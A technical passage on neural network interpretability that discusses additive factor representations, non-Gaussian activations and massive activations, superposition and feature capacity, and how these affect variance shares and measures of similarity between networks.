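These differences make sense given what each transformer had to predict. The next roll of a die depends on the die's bias but not on the last roll, so the network never needs to combine the two. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend on both the task and the current state, so the network must combine them to make a prediction. For a linear function, it must likewise combine the task with the current input, because the output is the product of the task's weights and that input. This suggests that additive estimates are safest before the layers where a network combines the factors to produce its answer.

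A large remainder can also come from a missing factor. In a fourth experiment, the sequences contained a hidden string of balanced brackets scattered among random tokens. At some positions, the identity of the whole string and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variance, and the running count of open brackets still left 58% to 84% unexplained. The complete sequence of brackets so far left only about 3% unexplained, so the network represented information about the brackets that the shorter summaries did not include.

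The same test works on a model's outputs. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests whether the log-probability of a correct answer is the sum of one term for the fact and another for the task used to ask about it. On unnormalised probabilities, the interaction between fact and task accounted for 41% of the variance in the final model. This does not measure additivity in the residual stream, because fact and task can interact in the outputs even when their contributions to earlier activations add.

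### Image models and larger grids

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, tested additivity with more than two factors at once. One of their image collections contains simple shapes in every combination of shape, size, orientation, colour, and horizontal and vertical position. They estimated a vector for each value of each factor by averaging the networks' representations of all images with that value, then tested how well sums of these vectors reproduced the representations of individual images.

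The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% in a random baseline. In a complete grid, this figure is the sum of the factors' separate shares, and interactions account for the rest. Uselis and colleagues first restricted the activations to directions useful for recognising the factors and equalised the variance across directions, so these percentages don't apply to the raw variance. Even so, large trained networks seem to be only partly additive.

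The more additive networks were also better at recognising familiar properties in new combinations. Uselis and colleagues proved that, under strict conditions, a network that does this perfectly must represent the properties additively and in directions at right angles to each other. One condition is that the classifiers make the same predictions whichever permitted set of combinations they learn from. Real networks came closer to having directions at right angles than to being additive. Directions for different properties had an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

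### Networks trained on known factors

Interactions can occupy far more dimensions than the factors themselves. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), for example, three variables can each take two values. The variable accounts for up to two dimensions, the value for one and their interaction for two. In general, factors with K and L values can have an interaction of up to (K − 1)(L − 1) dimensions. For 11 languages and 100 topics, that is up to 10 dimensions for language, 99 for topic and 990 for the interaction.

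A network can therefore save much space by representing factors additively. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers do this, using sequences produced by five independent hidden processes. They combined the five outputs into a single token, so the vocabulary gave no sign that there were five processes.

To predict each process, a network must track information that varies along two dimensions. It could represent the five processes separately, in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, or represent every combination of their states, in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, 232 of them for interactions. The theory predicted that capturing 95% of the variance would take 10 dimensions for the separate representation and 135 for the joint one. An untrained transformer needed about 100, and the trained one needed 11.

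The main transformer was only 120 wide, so it could not have held all 242 dimensions. But transformers with a width of 480 gave similar results, which means that a lack of space can't be the whole explanation. (The remaining 5% of the variance could still contain weak interactions spread over many directions.)

Shai and colleagues also varied one of the five processes at a time and held the other four fixed, as in minimal pairs. The dimensions they found for each process added up to 14, and all the data together occupied 12. So the processes shared few directions, and adding the separate estimates gave nearly the right total. In real networks, we have no known answer to check the total against.

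The transformer represented the processes separately even when each one depended on the outputs of those before it. Separate representation loses nothing as long as the tokens seen so far contain everything needed to track each process on its own.

To break this condition, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. A token that looks unlikely for one process is then more likely to be random, so the network should also give it less weight as evidence about the other four. Ideal predictions therefore require interactions, and a purely additive representation loses information.

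The transformers nevertheless began with the additive representation. At every noise level, they compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% of tokens replaced, they stayed close to that number, but with more noise they later used more dimensions and made better predictions. Measuring a partly trained network could therefore miss dimensions that it will later use for interactions.

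## Whether activations are Gaussian enough

Activations are jointly Gaussian if their projections onto every direction follow a bell curve. Their means and covariances then describe their distribution completely, which simplifies the mathematics. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), for example, models the strength of each feature as Gaussian for tractability.

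Calculating a variance share does not require Gaussian activations, because the derivation uses only averages and independence. The same is true of the cross-covariance and the participation ratio. The Gaussian assumption is needed to conclude from a correlation of zero that two activations are independent, and to convert correlations into bits of information.

### Canonical correlations and bits

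The mutual information between two activations is the average amount by which learning one reduces our uncertainty about the other. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

For Gaussian activations, we can calculate mutual information from canonical correlations. To find the first one, choose a direction for the first members of the pairs and another for the second members, so that the projections onto them correlate as strongly as possible. To find the next, repeat the search among projections that are uncorrelated with those already chosen, and continue until no dimensions remain. If the canonical correlations are r₁, r₂ and so on, the mutual information in bits is

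I = −½ × [log₂(1 − r₁²) + log₂(1 − r₂²) + …]

A single canonical correlation of 0.9 gives −½ × log₂(0.19), or about 1.2 bits. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.2 bits, and 0.99 gives 2.8.

Canonical correlations don't depend on how much variance a direction has. If we multiplied one coordinate by 1,000, it would account for most of the variance, but every canonical correlation would stay the same.

The formula can badly overstate the information when activations aren't Gaussian. In the toy network, pairs that share a language have canonical correlations of 1 and 0, so the formula gives an infinite number of bits. The true answer is 1 bit, because there are two equally likely languages. If noise is added to the activations until the correlation of 1 drops to 0.9, the formula still gives 1.2 bits. Any correlation above 0.87 gives more than 1 bit, which is impossible with two languages.

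The Gaussian formula can also miss information entirely. Suppose x is a single Gaussian number, and x′ equals x with a randomly chosen sign. The positive and negative products of x and x′ cancel on average, so the correlation is zero and the formula gives 0 bits, even though the two numbers always have the same size. We can count the missed bits in a discrete version, where x is one of 16 equally likely integers from −8 to 8, excluding zero. From x′ we then learn 3 of the 4 bits in x, everything except its sign.

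The variance share in this example is correctly 0%, because the average of x over both signs is zero. The two numbers are still related, though, and correlating their squares would show this.

If one member's activations are jointly Gaussian by themselves, the formula gives a lower bound on the mutual information, no matter how the two members are related. This guarantee applies to the random sign case but not to the two languages case.

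### A few enormous coordinates

The most obvious departure from a Gaussian shape comes from the few "rogue" dimensions mentioned earlier. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine similarity between random tokens in four early language models, all 768 coordinates wide. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed over 99% of the average. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, the similarities computed without one coordinate explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. The dominant coordinates responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

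In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that newer models also have a handful of coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) recounts. These "massive activations" occur at a single token position and hardly change from one input to another.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced how massive activations arise in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where they reach about 400. The researchers fed the model sequences of five random tokens. In the second layer, one coordinate of the input to the feed-forward network was about 8.8 for the first token, while all its other coordinates were below 2 in size. The network's output for that token contained massive activations, which the residual stream carried through the later layers. Random vectors with their largest value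 in the same input coordinate had the same effect, so the effect does not depend on the text's meaning.

Suppose a coordinate is 400 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its variance is about 160, more than the total for 100 ordinary coordinates with a variance of 1 each. Yet it provides only about 0.01 bits of information, because it is almost always 0. Its variance is also hard to estimate. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing none of the large values, in which case the estimated variance would be zero. A variance share doesn't require Gaussian activations, but estimating it can take far more data without them.

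*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports the share of variance along the single most variable direction in the middle layer of ten models. The share was 70% in Gemma-2-9B, 78% in Gemma-2-2B, about 97% in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. If language accounted for 10% of the remaining variance in each model and none of the variance along the dominant direction, it would account for 3% of the total variance in Gemma-2-9B and 0.01% in Qwen. This difference would come entirely from the dominant direction, not from how the models represent language.

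The opposite error is just as easy to make. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant direction mainly reflects the first token, so activations from matching positions in two texts would have a correlation of about 0.97 even if the texts were in different languages and on unrelated topics.

Counting features doesn't avoid the problem. Delisle and Tan found that sparse autoencoders use between 38 and 106 features, depending on the model, to reconstruct the dominant direction, and that separate training runs use different features. One dimension can therefore count as a hundred features. Their autoencoders for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

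We also can't tell from a coordinate's large variance whether it matters to the model. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the dominant coordinates near the output of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predictions. But according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, removing massive activations can make a model worse, because they act as biases that steer attention.

### Heavy tails

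Sparse features, which are absent from most inputs, also produce extreme values. Kurtosis measures how prone a distribution is to such values. It is the average fourth power of deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and equals 3 for a Gaussian. A feature that is +1 on 0.5% of tokens, −1 on another 0.5% and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 100.

The individual coordinates can still look Gaussian. If a coordinate is the sum of 100 such features, independent and equally strong, its kurtosis is only about 4. Testing coordinates one at a time can therefore miss strongly non-Gaussian features along other directions.

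In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) proved under simplified conditions that mixing many coordinates shrinks the excess of kurtosis over 3 in proportion to 1/width. A residual connection prevents this because it adds each coordinate's old value back unmixed. They also trained 24-layer transformers with and without residual connections. Activations developed heavy tails in the transformers with residual connections. They stayed nearly Gaussian in those without, which performed only slightly worse. So heavy tails depend on the architecture as well as on the text.

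*Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) tests the joint Gaussian assumption behind an information formula, although for attention scores rather than the residual stream. A kurtosis index that would equal 1 under this assumption was about 24 before training and 33 afterwards.

Sparse autoencoders are weaker evidence for sparse features than they may seem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares them with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns are partly random. These versions scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

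### Clusters and features that are often active

Activations may be closer to Gaussian within a category than overall. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) recorded activations from Llama-3.2-3B on texts sorted by topic, sentiment or emotion. Within a category, the values of a single coordinate had an average kurtosis of 3.2 to 4.0, depending on the collection of texts, and were almost perfectly symmetrical. Different categories often had different means, especially in the coordinates most active for them.

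The researchers also report that nearly all coordinates pass a test of normality, which allows the cumulative distribution to differ from a Gaussian's by up to 10 percentage points. This test is very lenient, since an equal mixture of two bell curves with centres four standard deviations apart would pass despite having two obvious peaks. The kurtosis figures are better evidence, because such a mixture has a kurtosis of 1.7, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

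In the notation of the earlier derivation, this suggests that u could be roughly Gaussian even when s is not. The formula can then still give more bits than the category could provide.

For some purposes, a single Gaussian is good enough despite the clusters. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) detects anomalous sentences with a single Gaussian fitted to RoBERTa's activations, and using a mixture of several Gaussians improved accuracy only slightly. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) used a model's activations on a prompt to predict the distribution of its average activation over the answer. They compared a Gaussian with a flow model, which can learn almost any distribution. The Gaussian's error score was about 1% lower than the flow model's on prompts like those in training, and 2% to 3% higher on two other collections of prompts. Averaging over all the tokens of an answer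 makes activations more Gaussian, though, so the flow model might compare more favourably on single tokens.

Not all features are sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied autoencoder features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed the directions of these dense features from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on the remainder, it learned almost no dense features. The directions are therefore a property of the model rather than an accident of training the autoencoder. Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so each pair covers one dimension. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others track how uncertain the next token is.

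Some pairs in the middle layers seem to change their meaning with the context. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers pushed the model along such directions, a language model judge could usually match the results to examples from the same text, but mostly not to examples from other texts. If the model assigns the two ends of a direction arbitrarily in each text, texts with the same content could have uncorrelated activations along it, much like the number with a random sign.

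### Replacing real activations with Gaussian samples

A more direct test is to draw artificial activations from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. No method that uses only means and covariances can distinguish the two sets, so if the network responds to them differently, it is sensitive to something those methods leave out.

At Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stefan tried this with GPT-2 small, replacing the activation at the last of ten tokens, near the start of the network, and then rotating it in random directions. When the rotation started from a real activation, the model's predictions barely changed until about 40 degrees, but they changed immediately when it started from a Gaussian sample. Stefan calls the stable regions around real activations plateaus, and suggests that the network may be correcting small errors. Stefan also raises the less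 interesting possibility that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations it would never produce.

A second experiment rotated real activations either towards other real activations or towards Gaussian samples. The predictions changed sooner when the target was another real activation. Stefan later helped develop the improved baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) and lost confidence in this result, because the original baseline may explain much of the difference. The covariance clearly mattered, since random directions that ignored it had much less effect than those that matched it.

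Sparse features don't fully explain the plateaus either. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from autoencoder features lack the plateaus found around real activations.

Other tests are less informative. Guda found that in seven models, activation lengths vary less relative to their average as width grows, at about the rate high-dimensional theory predicts. But many non-Gaussian vectors have this property too. For example, if every coordinate is randomly +1 or −1, the length doesn't vary.

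Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, to generate activations like those of two Llama models. They checked its samples partly with the Fréchet distance, which depends only on means and covariances, as the formula in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) shows. The best diffusion model for the smaller Llama scored 0.53, while two sets of real activations differed by 0.22. A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations should score close to 0.22, so the distance cannot show that the diffusion model learned anything a Gaussian would miss.

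### GPT-2 and an untrained copy

In an online discussion about what networks learn, one participant used the Gaussian formula to estimate the mutual information between GPT-2 and a randomly initialised network of the same size at every level of the residual stream. The estimates seemed surprisingly high. They fell as the participant added data but appeared to level off above zero. The participant couldn't tell whether the information was real or came from errors in the estimated covariances.

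Sampling error could easily produce high values, because a search over many directions always finds some that correlate by chance. With 768 dimensions in each network, the formula gives about 46 bits from 10,000 tokens and about 4 bits from 100,000 tokens, even if the activations are Gaussian and independent.

Some of the information is probably real, because both networks process the same text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that random networks may largely preserve the structure of their inputs. They found that sparse autoencoders often reconstruct activations from random and trained transformers about equally well, but do much worse when random Gaussian vectors replace the token vectors at the input. This suggests part of the non-Gaussian structure comes from the text and not from training,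 although the substitution also changes the covariances.

Shuffling the tokens of one network and repeating the calculation would show how much of the estimate is due to sampling error. At the input, an activation depends only on the token and its position. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 1,024 positions, so the two networks can't share more than about 26 bits there, and any higher estimate must be wrong.

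### Remedies and their limits

Leaving out the first token is the simplest way to deal with massive activations, but it doesn't always work. Delisle and Tan found that in Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it lowered that share only to 99.7%.

Removing the dominant direction itself is more reliable. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders without it, 73% to 99.5% of the 50 most important features recurred across training runs in the affected models, compared with 4% to 39.5% when it was left in. How many directions to remove is less clear. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top seven, which generally made similarities between words agree better with human judgments, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, while no number helped much for GPT-2. Removing a direction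 that a capability uses will also make the capability's share come out too low, so reporting the share both before and after removal is worthwhile.

Standardising the coordinates (dividing each by its standard deviation) gave the best agreement with human judgments in the same comparison. It can fail when a dominant direction is spread over several coordinates. Suppose that two coordinates have equal variance and nearly always move together, so that 99% of their variance lies along the diagonal between them. Standardising leaves that 99% unchanged. It also doesn't make the activations more Gaussian, because rescaling a coordinate doesn't change its kurtosis.

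Rank correlations replace each value with its position in sorted order, which limits the influence of extreme values. Timkey and van Schijndel ranked the coordinates within each activation and found that this improved agreement with human judgments, though often less than standardising did. For matched pairs, we could instead rank each coordinate's values across inputs and map the ranks to points on a bell curve. For a single coordinate, the Gaussian formula then gives a lower bound on the information. But rank correlations cannot detect the random sign, and a feature that is zero on 99% of tokens has too many tied values to fit a bell curve.

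If the shared factor is a known category, using a classifier avoids the Gaussian assumption. Identifying one of eleven equally common languages takes log₂ 11, or 3.46, bits. If a classifier can identify the language from an activation 99.7% of the time, the activation contains at least 3.42 of those bits. Punglia and colleagues exceeded this accuracy even after removing language directions, so nearly all the information about a text's language must have remained.

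Nearest-neighbour estimates of mutual information test whether pairs with similar first members also tend to have similar second members, so they would detect the random sign. They don't require categories or a particular shape of distribution. They work poorly with thousands of dimensions, where most points are about equally far apart, so researchers would have to reduce the activations to a few directions first. A standard version also can't return more than about 14 bits from 10,000 pairs, even if the true value is higher.

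Independent component analysis uses the non-Gaussian shape. Heap and colleagues describe it as looking for a linear representation whose components are as statistically independent as possible. For Gaussian activations, this has no unique answer, because once we equalise the variance in all directions, every rotation gives equally independent components. Sparse or clustered features remove this ambiguity, so the method could in principle separate the language and topic directions in the toy network without labels. But the features have to be independent. The standard version also finds at most one component per dimension, so it cannot separate all the features in a network that represents more features than it has dimensions.

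## What happens when features share dimensions

In the toy network of the earlier sections, language and topic each have their own dimension. Large networks probably represent far more features than they have dimensions, so most features must share dimensions. Researchers have worked out the effects of sharing mainly in very small networks trained on artificial data, where they know every feature and can read its direction from the weights.

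### Toy networks with a known allocation

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress n numbers, called features, into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct them. Each feature is zero with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network maps the vector of features x to h = Wx, where the column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. It reconstructs the features as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by a chosen importance for each feature.

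Without the ReLU, the network represents only the m most important features. Adding the ReLU doesn't change this when features are usually active, but as features become active less often, the network represents more of them along overlapping directions.

The smallest example has two features and one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, h is positive, and if only the second is active, h is negative. The ReLU sets the inactive feature's negative output to zero, so the network reconstructs both cases perfectly. It fails only when both features are active, because they cancel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) analyzes this example for features that equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The ReLU recovers 89% of each feature's variance when p is 0.1 and 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear readout recovers 50%, no matter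 how rare the features are. A linear classifier can therefore do badly on a feature that the network represents almost perfectly.

### Feature dimensionality and feature capacity

Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature takes up, which they called its dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call it the feature's capacity and write it as

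Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i. Shi and colleagues show that the two definitions are identical.

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Two features in opposite directions each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Three features spaced evenly around a plane have dot products of −½ with one another, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that capacities clustered at fractions such as ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles and ⅖ for pentagons. They thought there was a good chance that this geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model.

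Feature capacity is closely related to the variance share. If the features are independent and each have variance 1, Cᵢ is the variance that feature i contributes along its own direction, divided by the total variance along that direction. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula using WWᵀ, which for such features is the covariance matrix of the activations.

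Scherlis and colleagues proved that each feature's capacity lies between 0 and 1 and that the total cannot exceed the width. The total equals the width if the features fall into groups at right angles to one another and each group has equal variance in all its dimensions.

Toy networks often reach this limit, but not always. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a network with 160 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature was inactive 99% of the time. Every feature had a capacity of about 0.08, for a total of about 13. Under the study's usual cut-off of 0.1, all 160 would have counted as unrepresented. But the network did represent them despite their low capacity, since their directions were longer than those of features with a dimension to themselves and the network reconstructed the inputs well.

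### Where capacity goes

Scherlis and colleagues treat the allocation as a problem of dividing a limited amount of capacity among features to minimize the loss. The best network allocates capacity where it lowers the loss most per additional unit, so at the optimum this reduction is the same for all partly represented features. Features with a smaller reduction at every capacity get none, and features with a larger reduction even at a capacity of 1 get a full dimension.

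Sharing dimensions is worthwhile only if returns diminish, meaning that the first half of a dimension helps a feature more than the second half. Scherlis and colleagues found that, in a toy network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, whether returns diminish depends on the features' kurtosis. If the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a Gaussian, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. Otherwise, each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

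Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p, and its active values are spread evenly over a range centered on zero, its kurtosis is 1.8/p. Such features can therefore share dimensions if they are active less than 60% of the time. The table applies the formula of Scherlis and colleagues to six features in three dimensions, five of which have an importance of 1.

| Importance of the sixth feature | Its capacity if all features are active 10% of the time | Its capacity if all features are always active |
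|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

How much capacity a feature gets depends on the task and the architecture. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, it stays close to ½ over a wide range of importance and sparsity, because pairs of features pointing in opposite directions work so well there. They also found that if one feature in a pentagon becomes active more often, the other four move away from it and leave it more room.

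A feature's capacity therefore depends on how useful the feature was in training and how often it was active, as well as on the information it carries. Two languages that are equally hard to recognise could receive quite different capacities if one was much rarer in the training text.

### What matched inputs measure when features overlap

Let an activation be y = Az, where z lists the strengths of n independent features and the columns of A are their directions. We can centre the features and scale them to a variance of 1, so that a stronger feature has a longer column in A. In a shared-variable pair, the capability's features have the same strengths in both inputs, and we redraw the strengths of all other features.

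The dot product of the two activations contains a term for every pair of features, and each term includes the dot product of their directions. As in the original derivation, terms that multiply independent quantities average to zero, and this holds even if the features' directions overlap. What remains is the squared length of each of the capability's directions, and the variance share is

share = (sum of squared lengths of the capability's directions) / (sum of squared lengths of all directions)

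Superposition therefore does not bias the variance share. It does, however, break the link between variance and dimensions.

Consider 1,000 features with random directions of length 1 in a network 100 wide, where 200 of the features belong to the capability. The variance share is 200/1,000, or 20%. The squared dot product of two random directions averages 1/100, so each feature has a capacity of about

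1 / (1 + 999/100) = 0.091

and the capability's 200 features have about 18 dimensions in total.

The participation ratio is the capability's squared total variance divided by the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The squared total variance is 200² = 40,000. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared dot products among the capability's directions, which is 200 + 200 × 199/100 = 598. The participation ratio is therefore 40,000/598, or about 67.

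| Measure | Capability | Everything else | The two added | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Variance share | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Feature capacity | 18 | 73 | 91 | 91 |
| Participation ratio | 67 | 89 | 156 | 91 |
| Directions with any variance | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The two participation ratios are both correct, even though they add up to 156 in a space with only 100 dimensions. The capability's variance is spread over about 67 dimensions, but nearly all of that space also holds variance from other features. The participation ratio measures how widely a capability is spread, which indicates how much room it takes from everything else only when there is no overlap.

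The general formula for the participation ratio of k random directions in m dimensions is km/(m + k − 1). With 100 dimensions, 20 features give a ratio of about 17, which is close to the number of features. But 1,000 features give 91 and 2,000 give 95, so the ratio barely changes with the number of features once there are many more features than dimensions.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) avoids this by computing a participation ratio from the lengths of the feature directions instead of from the covariance eigenvalues. In the example, that ratio would be 1,000, the correct number of features. But computing it requires knowing the feature directions, which can't be read directly from the activations.

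### A dimension count that adds up

Matched inputs can still provide a usable count of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues propose an alternative definition of capacity. They first stretch the activation space until the variance is equal in all directions, then define a feature's capacity as the squared length of its stretched direction. These capacities add up to the number of dimensions in use, however the features are arranged.

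We can calculate the capability's total under this definition without identifying any features. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and C is the cross-covariance between members of shared-variable pairs, then

capacity of the shared features = trace of Σ⁻¹C

This works because C is the sum of the outer products of the shared features' directions, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ applies the stretching. The result also equals the sum of the canonical correlations. Dividing it by the width gives the index that Gamboa and colleagues considered and set aside. That index attributed 50% of the two-dimensional toy network to language.

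In the 1,000-feature example, the capability gets about 20 dimensions and everything else gets 80. In the earlier width-100 example, where a capability had 10 dimensions to itself and accounted for 31% of the variance, the formula gives exactly 10.

The alternative capacity is also the fraction of a feature's variance that the best linear readout can recover. For the two features in one dimension, it is ½ each, which matches the 50% limit that Shi and colleagues calculated. So a total of 20 dimensions for a capability with 200 features means that linear readouts would recover, on average, a tenth of each feature's variance. A nonlinear readout could recover much more if the features are sparse.

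This count requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible with fewer activations than dimensions and unreliable with only slightly more. After the stretching, a direction containing only a trace of noise counts as much as any other. This equal weighting makes massive activations harmless, since one enormous coordinate counts as one dimension at most, but it can also inflate the count for everything else by including dimensions that the network hardly uses. The formula also assumes that contributions add and that features are independent.

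Multiplying the variance share by the width also gives 20 dimensions in the 1,000-feature example, but only because random directions spread the variance almost evenly. In the width-100 example it would give 31 dimensions instead of 10, and it would be much less accurate in a language model where one direction has 97% of the variance.

### When overlapping features are correlated

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can benefit from giving correlated features overlapping directions, because each feature then contributes to the reconstruction of the others in proportion to the variance they share. This makes correlation between features a bigger problem for matched inputs.

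If two independent Gaussian features have directions of length 1, pairs that share the first feature give a variance share of 50%. If the features instead have a correlation of 0.5, and the second is redrawn conditional on the first, the estimate rises to 62.5% when the directions are at right angles. It rises to 70% when the directions have a cosine of 0.5, because the overlap adds a term to both the shared and the total variance. Balanced inputs remove this error too, even if the network learned its directions from text in which the features were correlated.

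### Comparing two networks

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that superposition distorts the usual scores for judging whether two networks represent the same things. One of these scores comes from representational similarity analysis. For each network, researchers calculate how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, then correlate the two lists of similarities.

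If both networks represent the same independent features with encodings A and B, this correlation is approximately the cosine similarity between AᵀA and BᵀB. These matrices contain the dot products between feature directions, so the score depends on which features happen to overlap in each network. Liu and colleagues derived the same result for linear centred kernel alignment, another popular score, and found that scores based on linear regression behave similarly.

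For unrelated random encodings, the score is close to m/n when the number of features n is much larger than the number of neurons m. Two networks with 100 neurons each and the same 1,000 features would score about 0.09. The score can be this low even when both networks retain all the information about the features. If few enough features are active at once, a suitable nonlinear method can recover all of them from either network.

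The scores can even put pairs of networks in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues simulated networks with 1,000 features each and found that pairs with only partly shared features sometimes scored higher than pairs with identical features, if the identical pair was more heavily compressed. Under their theory, two networks with identical features and widths of 450 and 150 would score about 0.20, while two networks that are both 450 wide and share only 70% of their features would score about 0.22.

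Variance shares avoid this problem if we estimate them within each network. In the 1,000-feature example, a second network with a different random encoding of the same features would also give the capability 20% of the variance, even though the similarity score between the two networks would be only 0.09. But shares can differ between networks for reasons unrelated to content, since one network may use longer directions for the same features.

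Random encodings are close to a worst case. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares small networks trained from different random starting points, by correlating the cosine similarities between their class directions. The average correlation was 0.17 to 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.25 to 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 when they were all correlated. Natural data contains many correlations, so real networks may arrange their features much more similarly to one another than random encodings would. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves this out.

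Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, analyse scores that match individual neurons across networks. If each neuron in one network represents a single feature and each neuron in the other mixes n features equally, the best match has a correlation of 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. They also trained toy networks with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons from different random starting points. For features that both networks represented, almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.

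### Sparse autoencoders as a remedy

If overlapping features are the problem, an obvious solution is to separate them and compare features instead of neurons. Both groups tried this with sparse autoencoders.

Liu and colleagues started with an easy case by giving the autoencoders the true features during training. There were 1,024 features, with 32 or 64 active at once. The features recovered from one network predicted the activations of the other almost perfectly, as long as the networks were wide enough for recovery to be possible in theory (roughly 110 neurons for 32 active features and 180 for 64). Autoencoders trained only on activations did somewhat worse, but still much better than a direct comparison of the activations.

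Liu and colleagues then compared 630 pairs of layers from the image models DINO and CLIP. For most pairs, autoencoder features from one layer predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's own activations did. This is consistent with superposition, but the features could also have predicted better without it, because the autoencoders were nonlinear and had twice as many features as there were neurons. They also trained each pair of autoencoders jointly, partly to reconstruct one layer's activations from the other's features, which is close to what the test measures.

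Longon and colleagues trained their autoencoders separately and included randomly initialised ones as controls. In the toy networks with 16 and 32 neurons, matching features instead of neurons greatly increased the score. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, and the score approached the correct value of 1. With 8 neurons, the score fell, perhaps because the two networks represented different features.

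Results for full-sized image networks were mixed. In a vision transformer, the autoencoders raised the matching score in both layers tested, and more in the deeper one. In ResNet50, they raised it in a deep layer but lowered it in a middle one. When the researchers used the networks to predict brain scans of one participant looking at images, switching from neurons to autoencoder features improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. Results were similar for the other three participants. But using autoencoder features for both networks in a linear regression usually made the predictions worse than using neurons, probably because the reconstruction errors accumulate. Longon and colleagues note that they can't check the true arrangement of features in full-sized networks, so the autoencoders may be constructing new representations instead of separating existing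 ones.

The correct features can be identifiable in principle. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that activations are exact sums of a few features and that the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of them. It considers dictionaries in which neither the total number of entries nor the number used per input can be reduced without increasing the other, and proves that any such dictionary other than the true one must use at least twice as many entries on some inputs. Real autoencoders reconstruct activations only approximately, so this guarantee does not apply to them directly.

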